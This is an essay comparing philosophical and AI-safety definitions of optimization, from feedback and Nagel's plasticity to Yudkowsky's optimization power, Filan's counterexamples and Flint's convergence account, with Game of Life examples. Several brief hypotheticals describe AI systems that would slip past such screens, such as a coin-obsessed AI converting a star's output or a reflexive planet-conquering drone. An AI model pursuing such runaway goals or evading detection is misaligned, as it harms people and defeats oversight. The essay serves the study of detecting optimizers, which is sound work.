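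Bedau proposes that the pendulum lacks a goal because its return to rest is of no value to anything. If the marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, although the marble would roll exactly as before. He treats value only as a necessary condition, and allows that an intended benefit may be enough to meet it. This condition is much too narrow for AI safety, because a neural network might pursue a goal that nobody intended and that benefits nobody, which is the case Filan most wanted to detect.

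Nagel left open whether the line between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes a passage from Nagel's 1961 book about how people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and stopped doing so as physics improved. Nagel's own condition gives grounds for doubt, because whether a system meets it depends on what the observer treats as a law of nature and what as the structure of the system. Anyone who uses the condition should settle that as part of the frame.

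### Searching for something that does not exist

Feedback definitions can also miss clear cases of purpose. A cat that waits at an empty mousehole is trying to catch a mouse. On the 1943 definition, its goal would be a correlation with another object, but there is no mouse for the cat to correlate with or receive signals from. The same problem arises for a torpedo that circles in an empty sea, even if its machinery is working perfectly. Israel Scheffler made the missing goal object a standard objection to cybernetic accounts.

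A thermostat mostly avoids the problem of a goal that doesn't exist. If the dial is at 30 degrees and the heater is too weak to get the room above 24, the contact stays closed and the heater stays on. The setting is in the device, so the error exists even though the room never reaches 30 degrees. A similar answer for the cat would place a representation of the mouse in its head. The definition would then be mechanistic, and close to Taylor's appeal to beliefs and desires.

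Asking what the cat would do if there were a mouse keeps the definition behavioural, but it doesn't pick out the cat's goal, because the cat would also drink a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't waiting for cream. It is also hard to say what someone looking for the largest prime number would do if there were one, since no such number can exist. Taylor's account handles both cases easily, because it is possible to want something that does not or cannot exist.

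### Verdicts on the standard cases

The table uses the narrower, teleological sense of 1943, with its energy requirement, and Nagel's definition with the independence condition as he intended it.

| Case | Feedback definition of 1943 | Nagel's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, with staying by the path as the goal | No | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Liver, with its owner's bank balance as the goal | No | No |
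| Ball in a valley | No, its behaviour is passive | No, but Bedau's objection applies |
| Empty board | Unclear, since cells have no energy | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, together with a heater and its fuel | Yes |
| Go player | Yes | Yes, if he usually wins |

Feedback definitions handle the liver correctly. It helps to regulate blood sugar, and both definitions can count it as directed at that. They don't count its owner's bank balance as a goal, because the liver does nothing different when the account is overdrawn.

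The rock does nothing to stay by the path, but a judge could count it as purposeful by picking a better target, such as being at the temperature of the air. A rock that the sun has warmed cools in the evening, and it loses heat faster when the difference in temperature is greater. This behaviour is plastic and persistent. With this target, the rock also seems to meet the 1943 definition. Its behaviour is active because it gives off heat that it stored earlier, much as the clock runs on energy stored in its spring, and the difference between its temperature and the air's controls how fast it cools. Nagel would say that the laws of heat fix the correction, but a blanket around the rock would change the rate of cooling, just as a different bowl changes the force on a marble.

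Nagel's condition does better on the empty Game of Life board. A small clump of live cells on that board may die out, but only because of the game's rule, which serves as a law of nature. Bedau's reply doesn't apply, because the board contains no structure that anyone could dismantle. The ball in a valley does depend on such a structure, since a digger could flatten the valley.

A Go player uses feedback, and a good deal of prediction, to adjust his moves to his opponent's. But a keen amateur who wins four games in ten doesn't compensate for most of the disturbances his opponents cause, and in the games he loses, the won position he is aiming for never exists. A thermostat with a good heater therefore satisfies both definitions more fully than he does.

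## Comparing results with chance or with the system's absence

An amateur who wins only four Go games in ten still does far better than someone who places stones at random. A definition can account for this by comparing a system's results with a baseline, so that a system may count as an optimizer even if it usually fails.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of this kind. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of weighing them, the simplest being to count them. The judge finds the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, and takes minus the logarithm to base 2:

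optimization power = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good ÷ number of all outcomes)

The result is in bits, and halving the share adds one bit. Suppose a stage manager ranks all 1,024 settings of a row of ten switches by how well they light the stage. The best setting scores 10 bits, because only 1 setting in 1,024 is as good. The fourth-best scores 8 bits, since 4 in 1,024 is 1 in 256, and the worst scores 0. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the share is tiny. Yudkowsky points out that someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

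A high score shows that equally good outcomes are rare, but it is weak evidence of the system's capability. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. This AI scores about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a sphere of solar collectors around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. Anyone using the score as a warning sign would miss this AI. A Go champion who wins also scores about 1 bit if the score is based on final positions, because roughly half of them are wins for his side. However, an empty Game of Life board of 100 cells scores 100 bits if the ranking puts emptiness first, because it is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns.

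Another reader asks whether the principle of least action would count as infinitely intelligent. Under this principle of physics, a thrown stone takes, roughly, the path with the smallest total of a quantity called action. The stone could have taken infinitely many other paths, so the share of paths at least as good as the one it took is zero, and its score is infinite.

Weighting the outcomes helps with the Go champion. Yudkowsky allows unequal weights and describes the baseline as how likely the outcomes would be if no optimization process were present. If random moves would beat the champion's opponent once in a million games, a win counts as about 20 bits. But a judge can't apply this baseline without already knowing what counts as an optimization process, which the definition was supposed to settle. The opponent is presumably an optimization process too, and would also have to be removed.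 A summary that accompanied a 2012 reposting of *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a more practical baseline, which is how likely the goals would be if only the process in question were missing.

Yudkowsky also regards a high score as strong evidence of an optimizer, since the outcome would be surprising without one. A commenter objects that this ignores how likely the outcome would be with an optimizer. If every optimizer achieves at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good. The objection is correct. For example, winning a lottery jackpot at odds of 1 in 16 million scores about 24 bits, but a brilliant planner with one ticket is no more likely to win than anyone else with one ticket.

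The score also depends on how the judge chooses the ranking. If a coin lands in some patternless sequence over 30 flips, a judge can rank that sequence above all others and give it 30 bits, which again fits the goal to the outcome. Yudkowsky answers that assuming an optimizer must shorten the whole description of what happens, including the description of its goal. Spelling out a patternless sequence takes about 30 bits, so calling it a goal doesn't shorten the description. Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description without an optimizer. A coin that always comes up heads fails this condition, because we can describe what it does without giving it a goal.

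Later attempts to improve on the measure have had limited success. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviewed several alternatives but found none that met all its criteria, which included not depending too much on how bad the worst outcome is. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), considered whether optimization could have a mathematical theory like Claude Shannon's information theory and reported evidence against this approach.

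### Comparing an object with what could have been in its place

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from a problem in ethics. A moral theory about satisfying preferences has to establish which things have preferences, and physics doesn't come with a list of agents. Oesterheld works with patterns of cells in worlds like the Game of Life. For a pattern s that exists at a given time and a utility function u, Bayes' theorem gives

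P(u | s) = P(s | u) P(u) / P(s).

The left side is the probability that u is the pattern's goal. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximize u would choose this pattern. P(u) is how plausible u is as a goal before anyone looks at the pattern, and Oesterheld suggests lowering it for goals that take longer to describe. P(s) is the overall probability of the pattern, which is the same whatever the goal.

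The comparison with a baseline comes from P(s | u), the probability of the pattern s given the goal u. For any goal, the probabilities of all the patterns that could be in the same place add up to 1, so if many of them serve the goal equally well, each has only a small probability. Oesterheld's example is entropy, a measure of disorder. Entropy almost always increases whether or not a given object is present, so people don't usually say the object wants it to increase.

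Suppose 1,024 patterns fit into a region. If all of them serve the goal of increasing entropy equally well, each has a probability of 1/1,024 given that goal. A goal that only the actual pattern serves gives that pattern a probability close to 1, so the evidence favours this goal by a factor of about 1,024. But if the goal was written to fit the pattern, its description needs 10 extra bits to pick out one pattern from 1,024. Each extra bit halves the goal's prior probability, P(u), and ten halvings cancel the advantage. A goal keeps its advantage only if its description is short and few patterns serve it well. Oesterheld hopes that meaningless patterns will mostly have constant utility functions, which make no difference to any decision.

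Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, because they involve every possible utility function. P(s | u) also depends on what a rational agent would choose, which decision theorists disagree about. More important for judging optimizers, Oesterheld treats "u is the goal of this object" as equivalent to "whoever chose this object had the goal u". The chooser can be hypothetical, but the equivalence removes the difference between a tool and its maker.

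### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan lists Yudkowsky and Oesterheld among those who have put forward definitions of a more general type. On such a definition, a system optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal scores much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or were doing some other random thing. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes the alternative to absence as randomly scrambling the system. The simplest way to write this is as a difference:

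gain = average score with the system − average score with the system absent or scrambled

In 2018 Filan gave two counterexamples. One, which he credits to Abram Demski, is a cap screwed onto a bottle of water. If the cap were missing or loose, or had a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate, or spill when somebody knocked the bottle over. Suppose an open bottle on a busy desk has a 1 in 64 chance of still holding its water after a month, and a capped bottle almost always does. If the goal scores 1 when the water is still there and 0 otherwise, the cap's gain is about 0.98. The cap scores 6 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, with its absence as the baseline. But Filan denies that the cap optimizes for anything. He considers it merely a rigid object, designed by an optimizer that wanted the water to stay in.

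Filan doesn't find this example very compelling, because Yudkowsky's full definition excludes the cap: describing it as a rigid object of a certain shape is simpler than describing it as something that pursues a goal. But Filan is uneasy about relying on this, because he thinks a system that optimizes badly in complicated ways should still count as an optimizer, even if those ways are easy to predict from its source code.

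His other example, the liver, is meant to be harder to dismiss because a liver is complex and has no short physical description. If Filan's liver were absent or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, he also finds it hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. His balance is therefore far above the baseline and close to the best possible result. Filan still thinks it is wrong to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. He considers it more accurate, though less precise, to say that it breaks down various substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

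One reader asked why describing the liver as maximizing a bank balance should be less precise than listing its functions. It may not be less precise to someone who knew everything about the rest of Filan's body, because they could work out in detail what his liver must do to keep him earning, whereas the list leaves most of the details open. Someone without this knowledge would learn almost nothing from the bank-balance description. So the liver is a stronger counterexample than the bottle cap, but whether it satisfies Yudkowsky's condition depends on what the judge already knows.

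Flint argues in *The ground of optimization* that his definition, which is about where a whole system tends to end up, resolves Filan's cases. *Defining optimization* still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case, because adding the cap is a small change to the bottle but greatly reduces the number of places the water could go.

### Where the credit should go

Filan's readers suggested several repairs. One reader pointed out that powerful optimizers produced both the cap and the liver, and proposed that beating the baseline shows only that a system is "downstream" from an optimizer for the goal. This correctly places the cap downstream from a designer who wanted to keep water in bottles. Filan objected that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no Holiday Inns without it. The reader then added that the optimizer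 must be among the causes of the system. This excludes the crust, which existed long before the hotel chain.

The liver is less straightforward. Livers evolved before there were banks, but somebody who gives up drinking to keep a well-paid job has shaped their liver partly for the sake of their income. The repaired definition would then connect the liver with an optimizer for income, which seems harmless because that optimizer is the person. But Filan started by asking whether a neural network trained by reinforcement learning is itself an optimizer. A definition of "downstream from an optimizer" doesn't help answer that, because such a network is always downstream from a procedure that optimizes for reward.

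Another suggestion was to look at what mediates an effect. The liver affects the bank balance through its owner's health, so it would be better to call it an optimizer for health. In principle, this is easy to test by changing the liver while holding the owner's health fixed. The bank balance stays the same, so the liver has no separate influence on it.

It is unclear where this reasoning should stop. The liver affects health only through the chemicals it releases and removes, so by the same reasoning it optimizes for those. A Go player affects the result only through the stones he places. If we hold the stones fixed, nothing else he does changes the result, so he counts as an optimizer for putting stones on particular points. The reader who proposed mediation saw this problem and suggested balancing mediation with a penalty on complex goals. Without that penalty, we could only ever say that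 a thing maximizes its own specific physical effects.

The two ideas work fairly well together. "Win the game" is far shorter than a list of every point where the player would put a stone in every possible game, so the penalty favours winning. "Keep the owner healthy" is also shorter than a full list of the liver's chemical effects, and mediation favours it over "make the owner rich". The penalty alone wouldn't be enough to rule out "make the owner rich", because the bank balance is also a simple goal.

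The same reader wondered whether the penalty should be relative to the judge's concepts. A medical scientist can describe what a liver does to the blood in a few familiar words, so for them this description might be better than "health", but a layperson would have to learn a lot to understand it. The verdict would then depend partly on the judge's education. The bottle cap remains a problem whoever the judge is, because its effect on the water is direct and "the water stays in the bottle" is a very simple goal.

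### A Go player with a stand-in

Comparing a system with its absence can also miss a real optimizer. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* shows this with a kind of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He used it to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Suppose a woman decides to shoot a man and does so. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist had put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. The chip never activates, so she seems responsible for the shooting, although she couldn't have avoided it.

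In Filan's version, he is playing Go and thinking about how to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan starts to play really bad moves, or dies or vanishes, Shin will take over and play even better.

Suppose Filan wins 60 per cent of games against this opponent and Shin would win 99 per cent. With winning as the goal, Filan's gain over his absence is 0.60 − 0.99 = −0.39. With losing as the goal, it is 0.40 − 0.01 = +0.39. The definition therefore implies that he is optimizing to lose. Scrambling him instead of removing him doesn't help, since Shin would still replace him. Filan notes that Flint's definition classifies this case correctly, though perhaps only if the opponent is weaker than he is.

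The reply that introduced Alice and her button questions whether this is a counterexample, since a player who cared only about his side's victory would be optimizing badly by not letting Shin play. If Filan has a different goal, such as winning by himself or having fun, he may be optimizing very well for that. The goal of winning by himself gives the expected result. He can't win by himself when he is absent, so his score is then 0 and his gain is +0.60.

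This plausibly describes most people who play Go for pleasure, but not everyone. A player might have bet his savings on his side's victory and not care who plays the stones. He would gladly give up his seat if he knew that Shin was there. He doesn't know, so he plays as well as he can, but under the definition he is still optimizing to lose. It would be a mistake to say that his goal is to win by himself, because he would abandon that goal as soon as he turned round and saw Shin.

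The reply concedes that mistaken agents are a problem, including for a measure by Vanessa Kosoy that uses randomly chosen policies as its baseline. It proposes averaging over all the worlds the agent might be in, given its evidence. If a player has no sign of a stand-in, then in most of those worlds there isn't one, and removing the player makes his side lose. Averaging also gives the right verdict on the man who bet his savings. But it requires a probability for each world. If the judge uses the same probabilities for every agent, agents who started from different assumptions will look foolish. Using each agent's own probabilities requires a method for extracting them from the agent, which the reply regards as part of an unsolved core problem.

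Letting the goal mention the system also creates a problem. "Filan wins by himself" can't come true without Filan, and neither can "this rock lies by the path" without this rock. If such goals are allowed, the rock has the largest possible gain over its absence. Requiring goals to be simple doesn't exclude the rock, since its goal is no more complicated than Filan's. A judge could permit only goals about things outside the system, but that would also rule out "Filan wins by himself", the goal that was supposed to repair the definition.

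### The standard cases under both baselines

The table uses two versions of the comparison, both without the extra conditions on descriptions and goals. One version counts all outcomes equally, and the other removes the system or scrambles its parts.

| Case and goal | Compared with all outcomes | Compared with absence or scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Rock: it lies by the path | High score | Passes if the goal may mention the rock |
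| Bottle cap: the water is in the bottle | High score | Passes |
| Liver: its owner's bank balance is high | High score if the owner is rich | Passes |
| Ball in a valley: the ball is at the bottom | High score | Passes if the goal may mention the ball |
| Empty board: the board is empty | Very high score | Fails |
| Thermostat: the room is at the temperature on the dial | High score | Passes in cold weather |
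| Go player: his side wins | About 1 bit for a win | Passes unless a better player is ready to take over |

Changing the baseline clearly helps only with the empty board. There is nothing to remove, and rearranging dead cells leaves them all dead, so the gain is zero.

Whether a thermostat passes this test depends on the weather. On a mild day when the room would be at 20 degrees anyway, a thermostat set to 20 makes no difference and has no gain, though it would switch the heater on if the room cooled. A similar problem arises in cold weather when two thermostats can each switch on the same heater. The room stays warm if either one is removed, so neither passes alone, but the pair does. Testing components one at a time could therefore miss any optimizer that has a backup.

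## Defining optimization by convergence on a small target

If two thermostats share a heater, it is hard to say which of them keeps the room warm. Alex Flint's definition, published in June 2020 in *The ground of optimization*, avoids this question because it doesn't divide the world into an optimizer and the thing it works on. The judge considers a whole physical system, such as both thermostats with the heater, the room and a power supply, and looks at where it tends to end up. An optimizing system has three features:

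- There is a basin of attraction, which is a set of starting states from which the system heads for its target.
- There is a target set, which is smaller than the basin.
- If something disturbs the system along the way, it still heads for the same target set.

Flint imagines sealing a building crew in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. From almost any starting arrangement of the bricks, the crew ends up with a house that matches the blueprint. If somebody takes down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it in the morning. But scrambling the atoms in the chamber would destroy the crew and put the system outside its basin. Flint says such a system "dies", and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin.

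His definition is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence, except that Flint is willing to let the pendulum in.

### A program that recovers from interference

Flint's main example from computing is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It looks for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The program starts with the estimate x = 1. At each step it calculates the slope of this function, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves the estimate a little way downhill:

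new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. After more than a thousand steps the estimate settles at about 1.41421356, where the slope is almost zero, and the program stops.

Suppose a programmer pauses the run and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later steps bring it back to 1.414. Most software can't recover like this. If somebody overwrites a variable that a web server is using, the server will probably crash or send the wrong answer.

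Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can represent, but the program he prints has a smaller one. If the programmer enters −1, the estimate moves to −1.414, the negative square root of 2. If she enters 0, the slope is zero and the program stops at once. If she enters 100, the slope is nearly 4 million, the next estimate is about −3,899, and the estimates after that are further off. Any number between 0.001 and 15 leads back to the right answer, so the program is still an optimizing system, but a less robust one than Flint suggests.

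### Flint's verdicts

A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, and does so again after a push. Flint therefore counts the ball and the valley as an optimizing system. The system can recover from changes to the ball's position and speed, but not from changes to its shape, since a cube wouldn't roll.

Flint also counts a tree as an optimizing system. In a sealed region of soil and air, any arrangement of atoms that includes a healthy tree or a viable seed develops towards a full-size tree. Cutting off a branch changes the final shape but not this tendency, and a felled tree can grow a new trunk. He argues that no part of the tree does the optimizing. Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but it doesn't drive the growth of this tree. The tree's DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and damage to the DNA of a few cells hardly affects the tree.

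A satellite isn't an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit and doesn't tend to return to the old one. Flint isn't quite consistent about this, since he later uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that loops stably through a set of target states. One reader added that air resistance slows a satellite in low orbit until it falls, so it is an optimizing system if the target is wreckage on the ground. Flint's verdict on the billiard balls depends on the target in the same way.

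Flint gives two reasons for excluding the bottle cap. First, the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Second, if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. A reader objected that the first reason depends on an arbitrary choice of basin, because someone could choose a basin that also includes states in which some of the water is outside. This is true, but then the second reason excludes the cap, since water outside the bottle has no tendency to go in. The reader's example, a cap that lets molecules in but not out, would make the bottle an optimizing system, and that seems right, because such a cap would gather water from the room.

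Flint declined to say whether the liver is an optimizer. Filan replied that it clearly optimizes for some things, such as stable conditions in the body, but not for its owner's income.

Flint's refusal to answer is a drawback for anyone who wants to know whether a neural network is an optimizer, because a network is only part of a larger system. To judge parts, another reader suggested that an object can solve a task if adding it to an environment turns the environment into an optimizing system for that task. For example, adding the crew to a chamber full of bricks creates a system that tends towards a house. But adding a liver to a person who lacks one creates a system that tends towards a high bank balance, so Filan's counterexample applies to this suggestion too.

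### An attractor by another name

In dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time, an attractor is a set of states that a system tends towards from a wide range of starting points. Flint acknowledges that his definition is very close to this. Vanessa Kosoy goes further in a review of *The ground of optimization*, where she considers the two concepts the same and the clause about disturbances redundant.

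The argument for redundancy is that a disturbance only moves the system from one state to another. If the new state is in the basin, the system still heads for the target, because every state in the basin leads there. The definition doesn't require convergence from states outside the basin. In the square-root program, for example, overwriting the estimate with 3 has the same effect as starting the program at 3.

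This works for a single disturbance but not for repeated ones. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 3 after every step, it never falls below 2.916, even though it is always in the basin. Flint's clause about disturbances would add something if it stated how often they may occur, but it doesn't.

Kosoy mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning, the ability to succeed in many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one is real. Kosoy also thinks a utility function describes an agent's goal more naturally than a target set does, because utility comes in degrees, whereas a state is either in the target set or not.

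### Toast, rockets and a starving animal

In 2021 a critic of Flint's definition collected examples of what it lets in:

- A slice of bread in a toaster that nobody switches off ends up browned or burnt, however it was lying at the start.
- A rocket that is set to burn all its fuel ends up with an empty tank, wherever it is and however its contents are arranged.
- Two chemicals that react completely end up as a third, whatever the proportions of the three at the start.
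- An animal in a place without food ends up with almost no body fat, whatever it weighed to begin with.

The critic concluded that nearly any process that changes systematically would count as an optimizer. Flint accepted a similar example, in which somebody adds a large black hole to a galaxy and the galaxy gradually falls into it. He agreed that his definition was therefore not yet a good definition of agency.

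The starving animal is the most awkward of these cases because the system converges on the outcome the animal is trying to avoid. The definition isn't strictly wrong here, since it applies to the animal together with its barren surroundings and doesn't attribute a goal to the animal. But anyone who reads the target set as the animal's goal gets that goal backwards. Similarly, a game of Go between a beginner and a champion tends towards the beginner's defeat from almost any opening. Knowing where the world ends up with an AI system in it is therefore not enough to tell us what the system is trying to do.

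The definition also misses some optimizers. One reader pointed to programs that solve an optimization problem in a single step. To minimize (x − 3)², such a program can set the slope, 2(x − 3), to zero and solve for x, which gives 3. It never has a rough estimate that improves over time, and it doesn't correct the answer if somebody overwrites it. Yet it solves the same type of problem as Flint's program, and more efficiently. An AI system that worked out a complete plan and then carried it out without checking the results might also fail to converge after a disturbance.

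Other goals have no end point. Somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because they would always prefer to go a little faster. Flint notes that the bank balance in his discussion of the liver has the same problem, because it has no upper limit. He admits that he can't handle such cases. He could replace the target set with a ranking of states and require the system to keep moving up it, but he worries that every system would then count as an optimizer again, because some ranking always fits.

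### Changing the target

Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from and how large they can be. For example, a self-driving car can recover if somebody moves it to another street, but not if they change critical parts of its computer's memory.

Duality is the extent to which we can separate what does the optimizing from what it works on. The separation is easy for a robot that moves a vase and impossible for a tree. But duality isn't a reliable sign of AI. A reader noted, and Flint agreed, that a well-designed AI system would keep working if one of its servers failed, so it wouldn't have the fragile core that makes the robot easy to pick out.

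Retargetability is how small a change would make the system pursue a different goal equally well. Changing a few cells of the robot's memory can make it take the vase somewhere else. A microscopic change to a ball or its valley generally won't make the ball roll to a different place. A tree is an intermediate case, because growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells. Flint suggests that such changes may point to something like the concept of an agent.

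The critic who gave the toaster example based a new definition on retargetability. Under this definition, an optimizer must score unusually highly on some objective. For each of a very wide variety of other objectives, there must also be a short, concrete change that would make the system score unusually highly on that objective instead. A change is short if describing it takes far fewer words than describing a suitable system from scratch. It must be concrete to rule out descriptions such as "a toaster, except that it is brilliant at making paperclips".

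This excludes the toaster, because knowing how a toaster works is little help in designing a machine for making paperclips. A human passes, because one could describe a change to their psychology that would make them obsessed with paperclips, and they would then use their existing abilities to make them. The critic soon dropped the requirement of a high score, because people can optimize for something and fail badly, for example by starting a war to make things better. Dropping it makes little difference to what the definition excludes, because every system scores perfectly on a goal tailored to it. Nearly all the exclusions come from the requirement that a short change be enough to redirect the system to another goal.

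It leaves several problems:

- A designer might entangle a system's goal with the rest of its workings so thoroughly that no short change could replace the goal. The critic proposed counting such a system if the shortest way to describe it is as the product of another optimizer, but found this solution somewhat ad hoc.
- An enormous collection of unrelated tricks, one for each objective, would pass if it came with a switch for choosing between them. The critic didn't mind, because anything so capable might well be dangerous.
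- An idle laptop passes too. Describing a laptop from scratch takes a great deal of text, but a general search program and a new objective take relatively little. The definition therefore can't tell a computer that is running an optimizer from one that merely could.

The critic's final, informal version addresses the last problem by defining an optimizer as something that does well on some objective for a reason that generalizes to many others. An idle laptop does well only on trivial objectives such as staying on the desk, and the reason it stays there doesn't help with anything else. But testing whether a reason generalizes is much harder than testing whether a ball rolls back. One test the critic suggested is to explain the system to somebody who isn't clever enough to have invented it, and see whether they can then build systems for other objectives.

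The critic also doubted that the question matters much. An alien drone that conquered planets purely by reflex wouldn't be an optimizer on these definitions, but it would be just as dangerous as one. Anyone who screens AI systems only for retargetability would miss a system like that.

### Eaters, gliders and the empty board

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines robustness exactly in a world simple enough to check by hand. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

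A pattern is a complete state of the grid. The system under test is a pattern p with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings are another pattern, called the context c. To combine them, we place p in c, overwriting whatever was there, with a margin of one dead cell around p's live cells. A property P is a set of patterns and serves as the target. Then, for a set of contexts C:

p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in C, the board that combines p and c reaches P after some number of steps.

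Disturbances are part of the context. For example, a collision after 40 steps is represented by a context containing something that takes 40 steps to arrive. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P.

The clearest example of an optimizing system is the eater, a small pattern that doesn't change when left alone. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the board. If a glider hits an eater in the right way, the glider vanishes and the eater regains its shape. So the eater is robust for the property "only the eater is left" within a set of contexts that contain such gliders. The paper compares the eater to the ball in the valley. It compares a glider to a satellite, because a glider that gets knocked off course doesn't return to it.

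The counterpart of the bottle cap is the block, a square of four live cells, which the paper doesn't count as an optimizing system. One commenter noted that a block recovers from the deletion of any one of its cells. The missing cell has three live neighbours, so it comes back to life at the next step. But adding a live cell next to the block can destroy it. The block therefore converges on a target after some disturbances, and the only reason to class it with the bottle cap is that its basin is small.

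The eater isn't very robust either, because it can handle only gliders on certain paths. According to the comments, changing almost anything in a typical pattern makes it disintegrate, and in 2021 nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

Similarly, a pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some small change produces a pattern that is robust for that goal, within the same set of contexts for every goal. For example, we can rotate a glider gun, which keeps producing gliders, to send them to any quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer can produce many different outputs if we change its input. The paper points out that retargetability may conflict with robustness. If a small change can redirect a pattern, a stray glider might make that change by accident.

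The withdrawn example of the empty board shows how broad this approach still is. Suppose a square of 100 cells on an otherwise empty board contains at most two live cells. No live cell then has two live neighbours and no dead cell has three, so the board is empty after one step. There are 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 such boards, including the empty one, so under Flint's definition they form a basin of 5,051 states with a target set of one.

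If a block is placed a few cells away from the square, the stray cells die as before, leaving only the block. The basin again has 5,051 states and the target set has one, so the block appears to be exactly as strong an optimizer as the empty board, although it has no effect on the stray cells. The same calculation works for any unchanging pattern.

The commenter who was happy to count all finite patterns as optimizing systems gave a comparison from astronomy. If two planets 20 light years away are about to collide, the universe as a whole is converging on their collision whatever people on Earth do. The commenter would treat the planets and the Earth as two independent systems. Separating the block from the rest of the board in the same way correctly implies that the block doesn't cause the stray cells to die, but it also makes the empty part of the board an optimizing system on its own.

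Comparing the pattern with its absence works better here. Suppose the target is a board with nothing left on it except the pattern. The stray cells would die even without the block, but the gliders would travel forever without the eater. So the eater makes a difference, while the block and the empty board make none. However, this comparison has the weaknesses of any baseline, including trouble with stand-ins.

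### How large is a target?

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, so anyone applying the definition needs to measure both. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* lists several ways to measure size but doesn't choose between them. One could count the patterns in the set, average the number of live cells in them, or use the length of the shortest program that describes the set.

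These measures disagree. A target containing only the empty board and a target containing only one particular scatter of 1,000 live cells each have one member, but the second is much larger when measured by live cells or by length of description. The set of all boards with an odd number of live cells has infinitely many members but a very short description.

*algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* measures convergence by how much optimization reduces an observer's initial uncertainty about which state a system is in. A skilled chess player, for example, steers many different midgame positions towards checkmate. If all starting states are equally likely and all lead to a single state, the reduction in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of starting states. For the 5,051 boards, it is about 12.3 bits.

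However, this number is easy to inflate. A program that only sets an 8-bit variable to zero scores 8 bits, because 256 starting values lead to one final value. With a 64-bit variable, it scores 64 bits for doing the same thing. Its score is at least as high as that of a program that finds a square root and stores it in a variable of the same size. One of Flint's readers raised this problem and suggested choosing the simplest state space that fits the system, but doubted that two observers would always agree on which one that is.

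The choice of state space matters even more because, in classical mechanics, different complete states of a closed system never merge. If two balls start at different heights in identical valleys, both end up at the bottom, but the ball that started higher leaves its surroundings slightly warmer. If the judge takes every atom into account, the set of possible states is as large at the end as at the beginning, and nothing converges. The ball converges on the bottom only if the judge considers its position and speed and ignores the heat.

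The Game of Life is different because its rule can turn many boards into the same one, so complete states can converge. Examples from it may therefore make the definition look more objective than it is in the physical world.

Flint is inconsistent about what he compares the target with. He denies that the universe is an optimizing system, except perhaps an extremely weak one, although it tends towards maximum disorder. His reason is that almost all possible states are disordered, so the target is nearly as large as the basin. For the tree, however, he compares full-grown trees with all the ways of arranging the same atoms, most of which are a haze of gas. Under his definition, the comparison should be with the basin, which contains only arrangements with a viable tree or seed. A full-grown tree can divide its branches in far more ways than a seed can lie in the soil, so full-grown trees may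 well make up most of the basin. If so, the tree should be excluded for the same reason as the universe.

The tree meets the definition if we describe it only by its height, because many starting heights lead to the same final height. But the universe also meets it if we describe it by a single number, such as its degree of disorder. Anyone who wants to include one and exclude the other needs a reason for choosing the variables other than getting that result.

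### Accepting a broad class

The table shows how the standard cases fare under Flint's definition, and whether a short change could redirect them to many other goals.

| Case | Converges on a small target | Easy to redirect to many goals |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Not on lying by the path, but on the temperature of the air | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Liver | No answer for the liver alone, yes for the person and the economy | No |
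| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | No |
| Empty board | Yes, after stray cells | No |
| Thermostat, with heater and room | Yes | Only to other temperatures |
| Go player | Yes, if he wins from most positions | Yes |

Flint accepts the long list of passes in the middle column because he grades systems by their robustness. *Defining optimization* accepts it too, and adds that optimization may be a temporary feature of a system's history. This answers the worry that every closed system eventually runs down. Flint offers two other answers, which are to assume an outside source of power or to ask only whether the system tends towards its target up to some fixed time.

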